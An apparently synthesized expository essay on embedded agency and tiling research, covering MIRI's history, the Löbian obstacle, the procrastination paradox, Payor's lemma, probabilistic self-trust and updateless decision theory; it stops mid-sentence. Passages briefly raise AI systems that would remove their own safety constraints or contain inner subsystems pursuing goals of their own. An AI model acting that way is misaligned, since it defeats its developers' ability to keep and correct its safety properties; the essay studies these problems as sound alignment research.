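# What reviving the abandoned embedded agency problems would require

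## The unsolved problems and what was left of them by 2024

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Most mathematical theories of rational choice describe a decision-maker that is separate from its environment, receives observations and sends out actions, and has enough memory for a complete description of every world it might be in. Neither people nor machines running on physical hardware have that separation or that much memory. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same material, and can change its own workings or build other agents to act for it. Much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, whose researchers thought the standard theories would fail for advanced AI systems. By the end of 2024, most of them had stopped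 working on embedded agency, and the hardest questions were still open.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the contrast through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which for him is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do with a given input. He doesn't need to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no function to feed inputs to, and her actions are themselves facts about the world that contains her. Because she is a small part of that world, she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can also alter herself, for better or worse.

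Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program $q$ that could have produced its observations so far, gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy in the way AIXI lets us understand Alexei, and they sorted what was missing into four overlapping groups of problems.

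In *decision theory*, an agent usually picks the action that scores highest on some function, but an agent that can work out its own behavior has trouble defining that function. If Emmy knows that she will not take action A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of any outcome given A is undefined (0/0).

*Embedded world-models* is the problem of how an agent can form useful beliefs about a world that is too big to fit inside it and whose true description is not among the agent's hypotheses.

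*Robust delegation* is the problem of how an agent can trust its successor, which is either a modified version of itself or another agent it builds to act for it. The original agent decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor is much more intelligent, so the original needs some assurance that the successor will use that intelligence to pursue the original's goals.

*Subsystem alignment* is the same worry about an agent's own parts. An agent that solves problems by searching a large space of possible programs may find one that pursues a goal of its own.

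### Trusting what one cannot predict

The central difficulty of robust delegation shows up in chess. A weaker player cannot predict every move of a stronger program, because anyone who could would play as well as the program by making those moves. Yet, as *Vinge's Principle* points out on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, the more powerful the program is, the more confident onlookers become that it will win, even as they become less sure of its next move. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, let it play without knowing what it would do. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, their confidence came from understanding how it searched through possible continuations.

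Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a smarter agent on general grounds, without predicting its particular actions. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argued in *Vingean Reflection* that any theory of self-improvement has to allow for such reasoning, because an agent that could predict its successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

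The subject also depends on the term "tiling", which comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). The paper models agents whose decision systems approve building very similar agents, which then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A property tiles if agents that have it, when able to modify themselves, choose changes that keep it. Suppose the chess program could rewrite its own code. "Plays to win" would tile if every rewrite the program chose still played to win, even if the search method, the opening book and everything else changed. Exact copying would be easy but would not improve the program. Abram Demski, replying to a reader of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), described the difficulty as one of trust, since the agent has to rely on something at least as intelligent as itself, which it cannot predict in detail.

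Ordinary Bayesian decision theory cannot represent this kind of trust because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant observe that, for such an agent, knowing that its future self will be rational is the same as knowing which optimal policy that self will follow. The agent never has to trust its future self on general grounds alone. The early work therefore used agents that search for formal proofs about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, though they did not expect real agents to run on proofs. The approach soon met the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, an agent relying on proofs cannot endorse a successor that relies on the same proof system.

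### What remained open

Research on self-trust and trust in successors never moved beyond special cases. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the results that existed in 2019 covered only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above a set threshold. They called for tiling results about more useful procedures "under weaker assumptions".

One candidate was updateless decision theory (UDT), which judges responses to observations by the agent's original prior rather than by its updated beliefs. An agent that settles all its responses in advance has no later self with different priorities. But planning this way takes far more computation. With 10 possible actions and 20 possible observations, an agent has 10 actions to compare once it has seen something, but $10^{20}$ complete plans to compare beforehand. The earlier, less capable agent has to make that larger comparison,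 which is hard to reconcile with Vingean reflection, where the earlier agent leaves the details to the later one.

A second open problem was how an agent should reason about itself under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not had time to compute. One such fact is what a successor will conclude after thinking longer. The natural approach, assigning probabilities to unproved statements and updating them as proofs come in, fails because no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. The correct hypothesis is therefore missing from the start, and beliefs keep fluctuating with each new theorem instead of converging.

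Logical induction, a 2016 method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements and improving them over time, gets around this by lowering the standard. A logical inductor has to resist guaranteed-loss bets only when they rest on quickly computable consequences, whereas a perfect Bayesian resists all such bets. Reflective oracles instead let Bayesian agents hold hypotheses about themselves, but only by assuming that a computation can foresee the output of any computation, including its own. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, rejected reflective oracles for this purpose because an agent with such foresight can predict its successor and doesn't need Vingean reflection. He knew of one limited tiling result for decision theory built on logical induction, and he expected to find the clearest open problems and the easiest new theorems in that area.

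He also warned that solving all of them could still reveal little about the question people care about, which is whether they can trust an AI system. The theorems under discussion concerned AI systems trusting other AI systems whose values were fully specified.

That warning leads to ontology, the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. Everything people value seems to belong to high-level descriptions, which include things like families and houses. None of it appears as such in a description of atoms. If an agent adopts a better model of the world, the new model may lack the things the agent was built to care about. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. It is a problem for tiling because an agent cannot check that a successor still protects people if the successor's concepts include nothing recognizable as a person. Andrew Critch's formal model of one AI serving several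 stakeholders assumed that all the parties shared an ontology. Demski wanted to drop that assumption, but called his ideas for doing so "murky and speculative".

### Why people stopped

The reason MIRI gave most often was lack of time. It had made this research its main focus in 2013, then moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy work in 2017 while a smaller team carried on. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a fall 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive; the median estimate was nine years away and the mean 14.6. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the Agent Foundations team, had grown pessimistic about this work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes",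 and that the team would leave at the end of the month. By December, MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) described technical alignment research as a whole, its own and the wider field's, as far too slow to prevent disaster.

This argument is about timing and does not show that the problems are insoluble, and some people close to MIRI thought its conclusion was too strong. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the January update. She considered research the organization's greater advantage over the medium and long term, and wanted some of it to draw on the experience in agent foundations. A comment under the same update argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, and that physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity arrived quite suddenly. The small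 number of people is the stronger point, because so few attempts are only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. However, they are no evidence that the problem will be solved within nine years, and a list of sudden breakthroughs leaves out the problems that never had one.

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, had already complained that the work was too distant from deep learning in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Highly reliable agent design included decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, among other topics. Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying, but he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. For AIXI, the obvious candidate, he could report only that two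 accomplished machine learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. He gave mature work of this kind about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping the builders of the first advanced AI systems if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10 percent chance once he allowed for the alternatives. He thought it very likely that parts of his assessment were miscalibrated or mistaken.

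Large language models strengthened the complaint. Formally, a decision theory is a short rule that operates on a separate model of the world. A trained network stores whatever decision rule and world model it has in the same weights, and nobody knows how to extract the rule.

Demski and Garrabrant answered this objection in 2019. They compared themselves to a theoretical computer scientist who studies an abstract algorithm that nobody will ever run, in order to understand something that also matters for the algorithms people do run. They said their work relates to most alignment research as science relates to engineering, and in most cases they did not directly connect a puzzle about agency to a particular failure in an AI system. This is a fair defense of unrealistic models, but it does not answer Dewey's point about the track record, which only an example could do.

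Demski granted the third reason, that researchers had nothing to tell engineers. He wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that tiling results "remain very theoretical" and had a long way to go before they could offer concrete advice that wasn't already obvious. He suspected that this, combined with short timelines, partly explained why others had left.

### One researcher and four motivations

In the same post, from autumn 2024, Demski wrote that he was the only past tiling researcher he knew of who was still working on it. He was looking for collaborators for ten hours a week from January to April 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, and he had no funding for the work.

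That August Demski had named two motivations for the work, and by autumn he had four. The first is to find conditions under which AI systems will want to preserve their own safety-relevant properties. This matters even to developers who plan no self-modification, because a system that would remove its safety constraints if it could is in effect an opponent, and its developers must make sure it never gets the chance. The second is to find out when people can justifiably trust an AI system. They would be in the position of Deep Blue's programmers, with more at stake than a chess match. The third is to study the reverse case, when an AI would leave human decisions alone, as a model of corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it). The fourth is to use tiling to test theories of rationality. If an agent built on some decision theory would choose to turn itself into a different kind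 of agent, something is wrong with the theory. Demski holds that most existing decision theories fail this test.

His account of the field's condition also suggests what a revival would require. Several people would have to work on these problems and stay with them. The camp project is a small start. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) lists four mentees in the spring of 2025 and weekly meetings that were still going on the following January. A revival would also need theorems with weaker assumptions, which cover more than satisficers and do without logical omniscience, fully specified values or a shared ontology. Finally, the results would have to be relevant to real systems. Demski accepts this requirement on his 2026 mentoring page at MATS, a research training program, where he says that if the work goes well, it should produce relevant advice for AI engineering, including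 work on language models.

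## Why a logical agent cannot prove its successor safe

In the first formal models of trust in a successor, an agent takes an action only after finding a proof that the action is safe. The proof must be in a formal theory $T$, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and the agent has a definition of what counts as a safe action. Although nobody reasons about the physical world this way, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, defended the model as a starting point because source code is a natural subject for formal logic. They expected a self-improving system to use some such logic whenever it sought very high confidence in a property of a future version's code.

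Their agent has two parts. The suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts, proposes an action together with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as a fallback, such as doing nothing. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and uses the fallback if not. Anyone who believes the theorems of $T$ can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, however bad the suggestions are. The difficulty appears when the agent tries to reason the same way about a successor with the same design.

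### How Löb's theorem blocks the proof

Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Suppose the agent is considering building a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. Building it is an action, so the agent needs a proof in $T$ that this action is safe, and that depends on what the successor will do. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action $b$ only if $\Box\,\text{safe}(b)$. But it needs to know that $b$ is safe, and for that it needs one more step:

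$$\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{safe}(b) \quad \text{for every action } b.$$

In words, whatever $T$ proves safe is safe. People who use $T$ take this for granted, but the agent has to prove it in $T$. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "$b$ is safe", it follows that a theory that proves the missing step for every action also proves that every action is safe, so an agent using it would approve anything. An agent whose theory does not prove the missing step can't approve a successor of its own kind by this argument. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

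The proof of the theorem is short. It needs three facts about provability:

- *Necessitation*: if $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$.
- *Distribution*: $T$ proves $\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (\Box A \rightarrow \Box B)$.
- *Positive introspection*: $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$.

It also needs a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent, provably in $T$, to $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, or "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Any theory that can encode its own sentences as numbers has such a $\psi$ for every $\varphi$. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then $T$ also proves each of these lines:

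1. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, from the definition of $\psi$.
2. $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$, by distribution.
3. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$, because $\Box\psi$ gives $\Box\Box\psi$ by positive introspection.
4. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. $\psi$, because line 4 is what $\psi$ is equivalent to.
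6. $\Box\psi$, by necessitation.
7. $\varphi$, from lines 4 and 6.

If $\varphi$ is the false equation $0 = 1$, the assumption amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, illustrated the obstacle with a more everyday example. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the same theory $T$ as the machine and alerts it when it has proved the sentence that licenses some action. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within $T$, so the alert establishes that the sentence is provable, but the machine cannot infer that the sentence is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even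 though it knows in advance that the proof will pass. Likewise, if the machine itself finds a short proof that an astronomically long proof exists, it must still write out the long one before it may act.

### A weaker theory in each generation

The obvious repair is to let the agent use a stronger theory than its successor, a construction Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent using $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches $T_0$, where the argument no longer applies. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number.

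The decline is unavoidable for any agent that wants to fully trust its successor. Suppose $T$ proves that everything provable in $T'$ is true. Whenever $T'$ proves a sentence, $T$ can verify the proof and conclude that the sentence holds, so $T$ proves everything $T'$ does. $T$ also proves that $T'$ is consistent, which $T'$ cannot do. The maker's theory is therefore strictly stronger than the successor's, even though self-improvement is supposed to make the successor the better reasoner.

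The same problem affects the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares found that it cannot approve a rewrite that keeps its proof theory. They also found that it cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than carrying on, which it must do before rewriting itself. Carrying on means remaining a Gödel machine, whose theory it cannot prove consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine's verifier could accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one, and the machine can't rule this out.

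An agent can justify rewriting itself indefinitely if it settles for less trust in its successors. In 2013, Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is right about a restricted class of sentences. These sentences say that some condition holds at every time $t$, where a computer can check the condition for each single $t$. An example is "for every time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world up to time $t$". The theories still get weaker, but the sequence has no last member, so the agent never runs out of them. Claims about expected reward also fit the restricted form, provided that later rewards count for less and the weights have a finite sum. The rewards after any given time can then add only a bounded amount, so a comparison of two infinite futures becomes a series of claims about finite ones. An agent of this kind can trust its successors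 never to do something terrible, but not to eventually do something good, because no finite observation could refute a claim that something will happen one day.

### The button that nobody presses

Even if an agent could fully trust its successors' reasoning, it might put off a goal that has no deadline forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button at any time. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Because every later step is identical, it never presses the button.

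This is the procrastination paradox. Its formal version needs only the suggester, the verifier and the assumption that whatever $T$ proves is true. The informal version needs even less, only enough trust in the next agent's reasoning. The Löbian obstacle protects an agent that uses ordinary ZFC from the paradox. The agent can't prove that its later self will do as it should, so it rejects the option of waiting and presses the button. A way round the obstacle therefore has to let the agent approve successors that deserve it, without letting it approve an endless line of agents that each leave the work to the next.

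### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver's reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff starts with the rule for when the machine may act. If the machine may act on a proof of sentence $A$, its designers could also let it act on a proof of "$A$ is provable". That solves the problem of the assistant and the problem of the astronomically long proof. But this change is not enough, because the machine might prove "either $A$ holds or $A$ is provable" without being able to prove either half. Intuitively, that proof should be sufficient, since both halves justify the action.

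The case is harder when the license is a general statement, "$A(n)$ holds for every number $n$", and the machine has proved only that each instance is provable. No consistent theory of the relevant kind can always infer the general statement from this. Weaver takes $A(n)$ to be "$n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in $T$". Reasoning inside $T$, either $n$ encodes no such proof, which a finite check confirms, or it does, in which case $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything, including $A(n)$. So $T$ can prove that every instance is provable. If $T$ could then prove that every instance is true, it would prove its own consistency.

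Weaver's solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. One axiom scheme allows the step from $A$ to "$A$ is assertible", but Weaver deliberately omits the reverse step, from "$A$ is assertible" to $A$. The extended system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rule of inference preserves assertibility. Weaver also proved that, if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that such a sentence is assertible.

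The drawbacks are partly logical. Without the reverse step, the machine cannot infer that an assertible sentence is true, and it cannot use the law of excluded middle (every sentence is either true or false) when reasoning about assertibility. Restoring either brings back paradox. A machine can act on its assistant's results only if its designers have decided that assertibility is enough to license action. That decision is reasonable, but it comes from the designers rather than from the machine's own reasoning.

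### Giving up the knowledge that one knows

A decade later, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applied the same analysis to logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. In these logics, the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, the conditions for Löb's theorem are met. Ahrenbach describes a logic as crashing when the theorem and the logic's other axioms together imply a contradiction.

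The most widely used logic of knowledge, S5, fails because it contains the truth axiom $K\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ (whatever the agent knows is true). Löb's theorem needs only this assumption to show that the agent knows every sentence. The standard logic of belief, KD45, has no truth axiom, but it requires that the agent never believe a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem this requirement leads the agent to believe one.

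Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection, the axiom that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. Negative introspection, the axiom that an agent who doesn't know something knows that it doesn't, also has to go, because it implies positive introspection in these systems. Ahrenbach keeps the truth axiom and the ban on believing contradictions. The result is two new logics that tie belief to knowledge differently. In one, an agent that believes a sentence can't also believe that it doesn't know the sentence, while in the other it can't know that it doesn't. All that remains of positive introspection is that an agent who knows something can't rule out that it knows it.

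An agent in the first of these logics can believe "if I believe $p$, then $p$ is true" without being forced by Löb's theorem to believe $p$. But an agent that searches for proofs can't avoid the theorem this way, because its designer can't remove positive introspection. Positive introspection for provability is a mathematical fact about theories like $T$, since a proof is a finite object that $T$ can check.

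The knowledge operator in the new logics can also lead to a contradiction. Take a sentence $L$ equivalent to "the agent does not know $L$". If the agent knows $L$, then $L$ is true by the truth axiom, so the agent doesn't know it. Hence the agent does not know $L$. This is equivalent to $L$, so the logic has proved $L$. By necessitation, the agent knows $L$, which is a contradiction. Logicians call this the knower paradox. It uses neither Löb's theorem nor positive introspection, and both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the rules it does use. Avoiding Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent paradoxes of self-reference, at least for an agent that can form such sentences about its own knowledge, as Ahrenbach thinks humanlike agents must. The argument doesn't apply to the belief operator because that operator has no truth axiom.

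### Payor's lemma

Positive introspection is also what the researcher James Payor managed to do without, in a result about cooperation. Payor's lemma states that if $T$ proves $\Box(\Box x \rightarrow x) \rightarrow x$, then $T$ proves $x$. The proof takes six lines:

1. $x \rightarrow (\Box x \rightarrow x)$, which is true whatever $x$ is.
2. $\Box x \rightarrow \Box(\Box x \rightarrow x)$, from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
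3. $\Box(\Box x \rightarrow x) \rightarrow x$, by hypothesis.
4. $\Box x \rightarrow x$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\Box(\Box x \rightarrow x)$, from line 4 by necessitation.
6. $x$, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem assumes "if $x$ is provable, then $x$". Payor's lemma assumes "if it is provable that $x$ would follow from its own provability, then $x$". By line 4, Payor's hypothesis implies Löb's, so it is at least as strong. In ordinary provability logic the two hypotheses are equivalent, and anything provable with the lemma is also provable with the theorem. The lemma's advantage is that its proof needs no auxiliary self-referential sentence and no positive introspection, so it still holds in systems where Löb's theorem fails.

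Its original use was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* contrasts two ways for such programs to cooperate. FairBot, from earlier work at MIRI, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem. If $x$ is "both cooperate", then a proof of $x$ would make both programs cooperate, so $\Box x \rightarrow x$ holds and $x$ follows.

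A program designed for Payor's lemma cooperates if it can prove that a proof of general cooperation would lead to general cooperation. When every player uses this rule, the lemma's hypothesis holds and everyone cooperates. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch (2023) found that using the lemma made the proof of group cooperation about three times shorter than one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Payor explains on his website that he prefers his version because he found Löb's theorem unsatisfying as an account of how the players choose. His version formalizes the more natural thought that a player should cooperate if it can prove that the others would cooperate if it did.

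### A successor that takes the chocolate

In May 2025 Payor returned to the tiling problem itself with *Working through a small tiling result*, which uses a toy problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 post by cousin_it. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it is shown, as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate and a wide range of successors, but every program in any chain of accepted successors must also accept the chocolate.

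Some solutions are easy but useless, such as refusing all successors or accepting only exact copies of oneself. A more ambitious rule in the 2017 post fails because it accepts a bad successor. Under this rule, program X accepts Y if it can prove "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", where a winner is a program whose chains never go wrong. Let Y be a program that goes wrong by refusing chocolate. If X accepts Y, then X is not a winner, so the conditional is true because its premise is false. This reasoning can be carried out in the proof system, so a proof that X accepts Y would yield a proof of the conditional, and X would then accept Y. By Löb's theorem, X does accept Y. The post also gives a rule that works: accept Y if it is provable that Y can't go wrong in fewer steps than X. A program with this rule accepts itself, and it never goes wrong as long as the proof system is sound.

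Payor started from the more direct idea of accepting successors that are provably good. A bot is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors, and his first bot accepts Y when $\Box\,\text{good}(Y)$. This bot is in fact good, provided that $T$ is sound. To accept itself, though, it would need $T$ to prove

$$\Box\,\text{good}(Y) \rightarrow \text{good}(Y) \quad \text{for every } Y.$$

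If Y is a bot that refuses chocolate, $\text{good}(Y)$ is false, and the formula becomes a claim that $T$ is consistent. $T$ can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the bot rejects itself.

Payor's change is to the definition of good. A bot is now good in the new sense, $\text{good}'$, if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the new sense. The revised bot accepts Y when $\Box\,\text{good}'(Y)$. To accept itself it needs a proof of

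$$\Box\,\text{good}'(Y) \rightarrow \Box\,\text{good}'(Y) \quad \text{for every } Y,$$

which is trivial. The bot does not have to show that future safety proofs will be correct. It has to show only that whenever it accepts a successor, a safety proof will exist.

The revised bot accepts more than exact copies of itself. It accepts the original bot and every successor that the original bot accepted. A commenter objected that the circular definition of $\text{good}'$ might have many solutions, so that the bot would distrust variants using a different one, but later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. The bot still rejects some successors it ought to accept, such as one that accepts Y after proving that a *proof exists* that Y is good. To approve that successor, the revised bot would have to get from "provably provable" to "provable", which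 the old obstacle still prevents.

Payor presents the result as small. Someone had suggested the idea 13 years earlier, and he calls his version brittle because it works by inserting one extra layer of provability where the next bot will search for a proof. It doesn't give the bot any general ability to trust its own theory. He suspects the underlying problem is that a proof of fixed length is supposed to guarantee proofs of every length. He would like a theory that tracks proof lengths and produces the extra layer automatically, and he can't yet clearly explain why the technique works.

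The bot's designers also still have to infer "good" from "provably good." That inference holds if $T$ is sound, which they have to believe, much as Weaver's designers have to accept assertible licenses.

The change also depends on the kind of goal. Chocolate is a test that every bot must pass whenever it comes up. The matching definition for the button would call an agent good if it presses the button now or hands over to a provably good successor. Suppose an agent never presses the button and always hands over to an exact copy of itself, and let $g$ be the sentence that this agent is good. By the definition, $g$ is equivalent to $\Box g$, so $\Box g \rightarrow g$ holds, and Löb's theorem gives a proof of $g$. The agent is therefore provably good, even though neither it nor any of its successors ever presses the button. Soundness doesn't rule this out, because $g$ is true under the definition.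 Payor's method can pass on a promise never to do wrong, but it brings back the procrastination paradox when applied to a promise to get something done eventually.

### Whether probability removes the obstacle

Demski gave up on this route before Payor's post appeared. He told a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions looked much less suspicious. He also thought that maximizing expected value described agency better than proving a safety condition for every action. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, show that they tile under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and check what happens when those assumptions are slightly false.

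The reader had asked whether the obstacle mattered if some top level of the learning algorithm stayed fixed. This is a fair question for software whose checker is known and never changes. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that if programs may modify themselves only with changes that carry proofs, people can prove properties of the whole system. People outside the system can trust a fixed checker even if the system doesn't endorse it. Demski argued that in algorithms nobody understands, no one can rule out inner agents with their own views about self-improvement.

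The technical case for probability goes back to 2013, when Stuart Armstrong noted that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), he gave no positive tiling result on that basis. The paper sketches some for agents that maximize expected utility.

Probability helps because it blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. If $\Box A$ means "the agent gives $A$ a probability of at least 90 percent", distribution fails, because an agent can be 90 percent sure of $A$ and 90 percent sure that $A$ implies $B$ while being only 80 percent sure of $B$. Line 2 of the proof relies on distribution, so the derivation breaks there. An agent can therefore be confident that its successor's conclusions are mostly right without having to accept every conclusion.

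But if each handover to a new successor carries a 1 percent risk of going wrong, the chance that 100 handovers in a row all go right is only about 37 percent. A reader of Payor's post proposed that the risk should shrink with each generation. If it starts at half a percent and halves each time, the total never exceeds 1 percent, however many handovers there are. This is a sensible target, but someone has to show that successors meet it. Payor replied by asking why anyone should trust the probabilities on questions of safety. He believed that whatever works with probabilities could also be made to work in logic, once some missing pieces were found.

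Some limits carry over to probabilistic reasoning. A system by Christiano and colleagues used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Changing that agent's goal would help more than changing its logic. If each step of delay made pressing the button worth 1 percent less, trusting the next agent to press it would no longer justify waiting.

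Another limit applies to probability assignments that can refer to themselves. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that such a system must give probability zero to the combined claim that it obeys the laws of probability and satisfies an "inner reflection principle", roughly that it is right about its own probabilities. The system can still be certain that it obeys the laws of probability. The post leaves open whether a weaker principle would be consistent. An agent that uses probability does not have to prove its successor right, and it can escape Löb's theorem if its trust is approximate. But exact trust runs into a related theorem, so probability reduces the wider problem of self-trust without removing it.

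Demski still sees a use for this style of reasoning. He expects cooperation to play a part in important tiling results, and he hopes to use Payor's lemma there in place of Löb's theorem. The lemma suits a probabilistic setting. The second line of its proof needs only that an agent be at least as confident of a sentence's logical consequences as of the sentence itself, which is true of any coherent probabilities. The fifth line needs the agent to be confident of what it has proved. Neither line combines two uncertain premises, which is where the proof of Löb's theorem fails in this setting.

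## The restart of 2024: self-trust through expected value

Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle but did not yield a theorem. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, presents four short theorems, which they describe as sketches. The paper grew out of a 2024 draft for Iliad, an alignment conference. As far as they knew, nobody had published a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, even though the theory is meant to keep an agent's later decisions in line with what it would have wanted earlier.

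They define trust as a preference instead of a proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent trusts itself if its earlier selves trust its later ones in this sense. Trust is always relative to the available modifications. To decide whether to trust a successor, an agent only has to compare the expected utility of rewriting it with that of leaving it unchanged.

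### Deciding from the original prior

Wei Dai introduced UDT in 2009. The standard example used to motivate it is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. The agent knows these rules in advance.

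An agent that has seen heads and updated on it regards the $10 as a pure loss, so it refuses. Refusing is correct under the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential. A UDT agent pays because it keeps using the probabilities it had before the flip. Those probabilities make a policy of paying worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 and a policy of refusing worth nothing.

Now suppose that before the flip someone offers each agent a rewrite, for $1, that will make it pay Omega after heads. Their expected winnings are:

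| Agent | Keeps its code | Buys the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the coin | $0 | $44 |
| UDT | $45 | $44 |

The updating agent foresees that it will refuse after heads, and it would pay anything less than $45 to prevent that. The UDT agent was going to pay Omega anyway, so the rewrite would waste a dollar. Threats create the same kind of conflict. An updating agent may want others to believe that it will retaliate, but once they have attacked, retaliating would only leave it worse off, so it doesn't retaliate.

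A UDT agent still uses evidence, because its policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on the mugging for UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. In one variant, if the coin lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice flips. The agent should then pay if it estimates from them that the chance of heads is below 10/11. In the other variant, Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, and the agent should pay whatever it saw. In effect, the agent updates on the practice flips when Omega does. A commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* made the related point that an updateless agent can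 still learn, and that updatelessness keeps it from being harmed by information. The agent does need a reasonable prior to begin with, which is hard to arrange when it is still working out what its own beliefs imply.

### One decision at a time, or all at once

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses the response to one observation at a time. Write $\pi^*$ for the agent's policy, which assigns an action to every observation, $u$ for its utility, and $E$ for expectation under its prior. On observing $o$, the agent does

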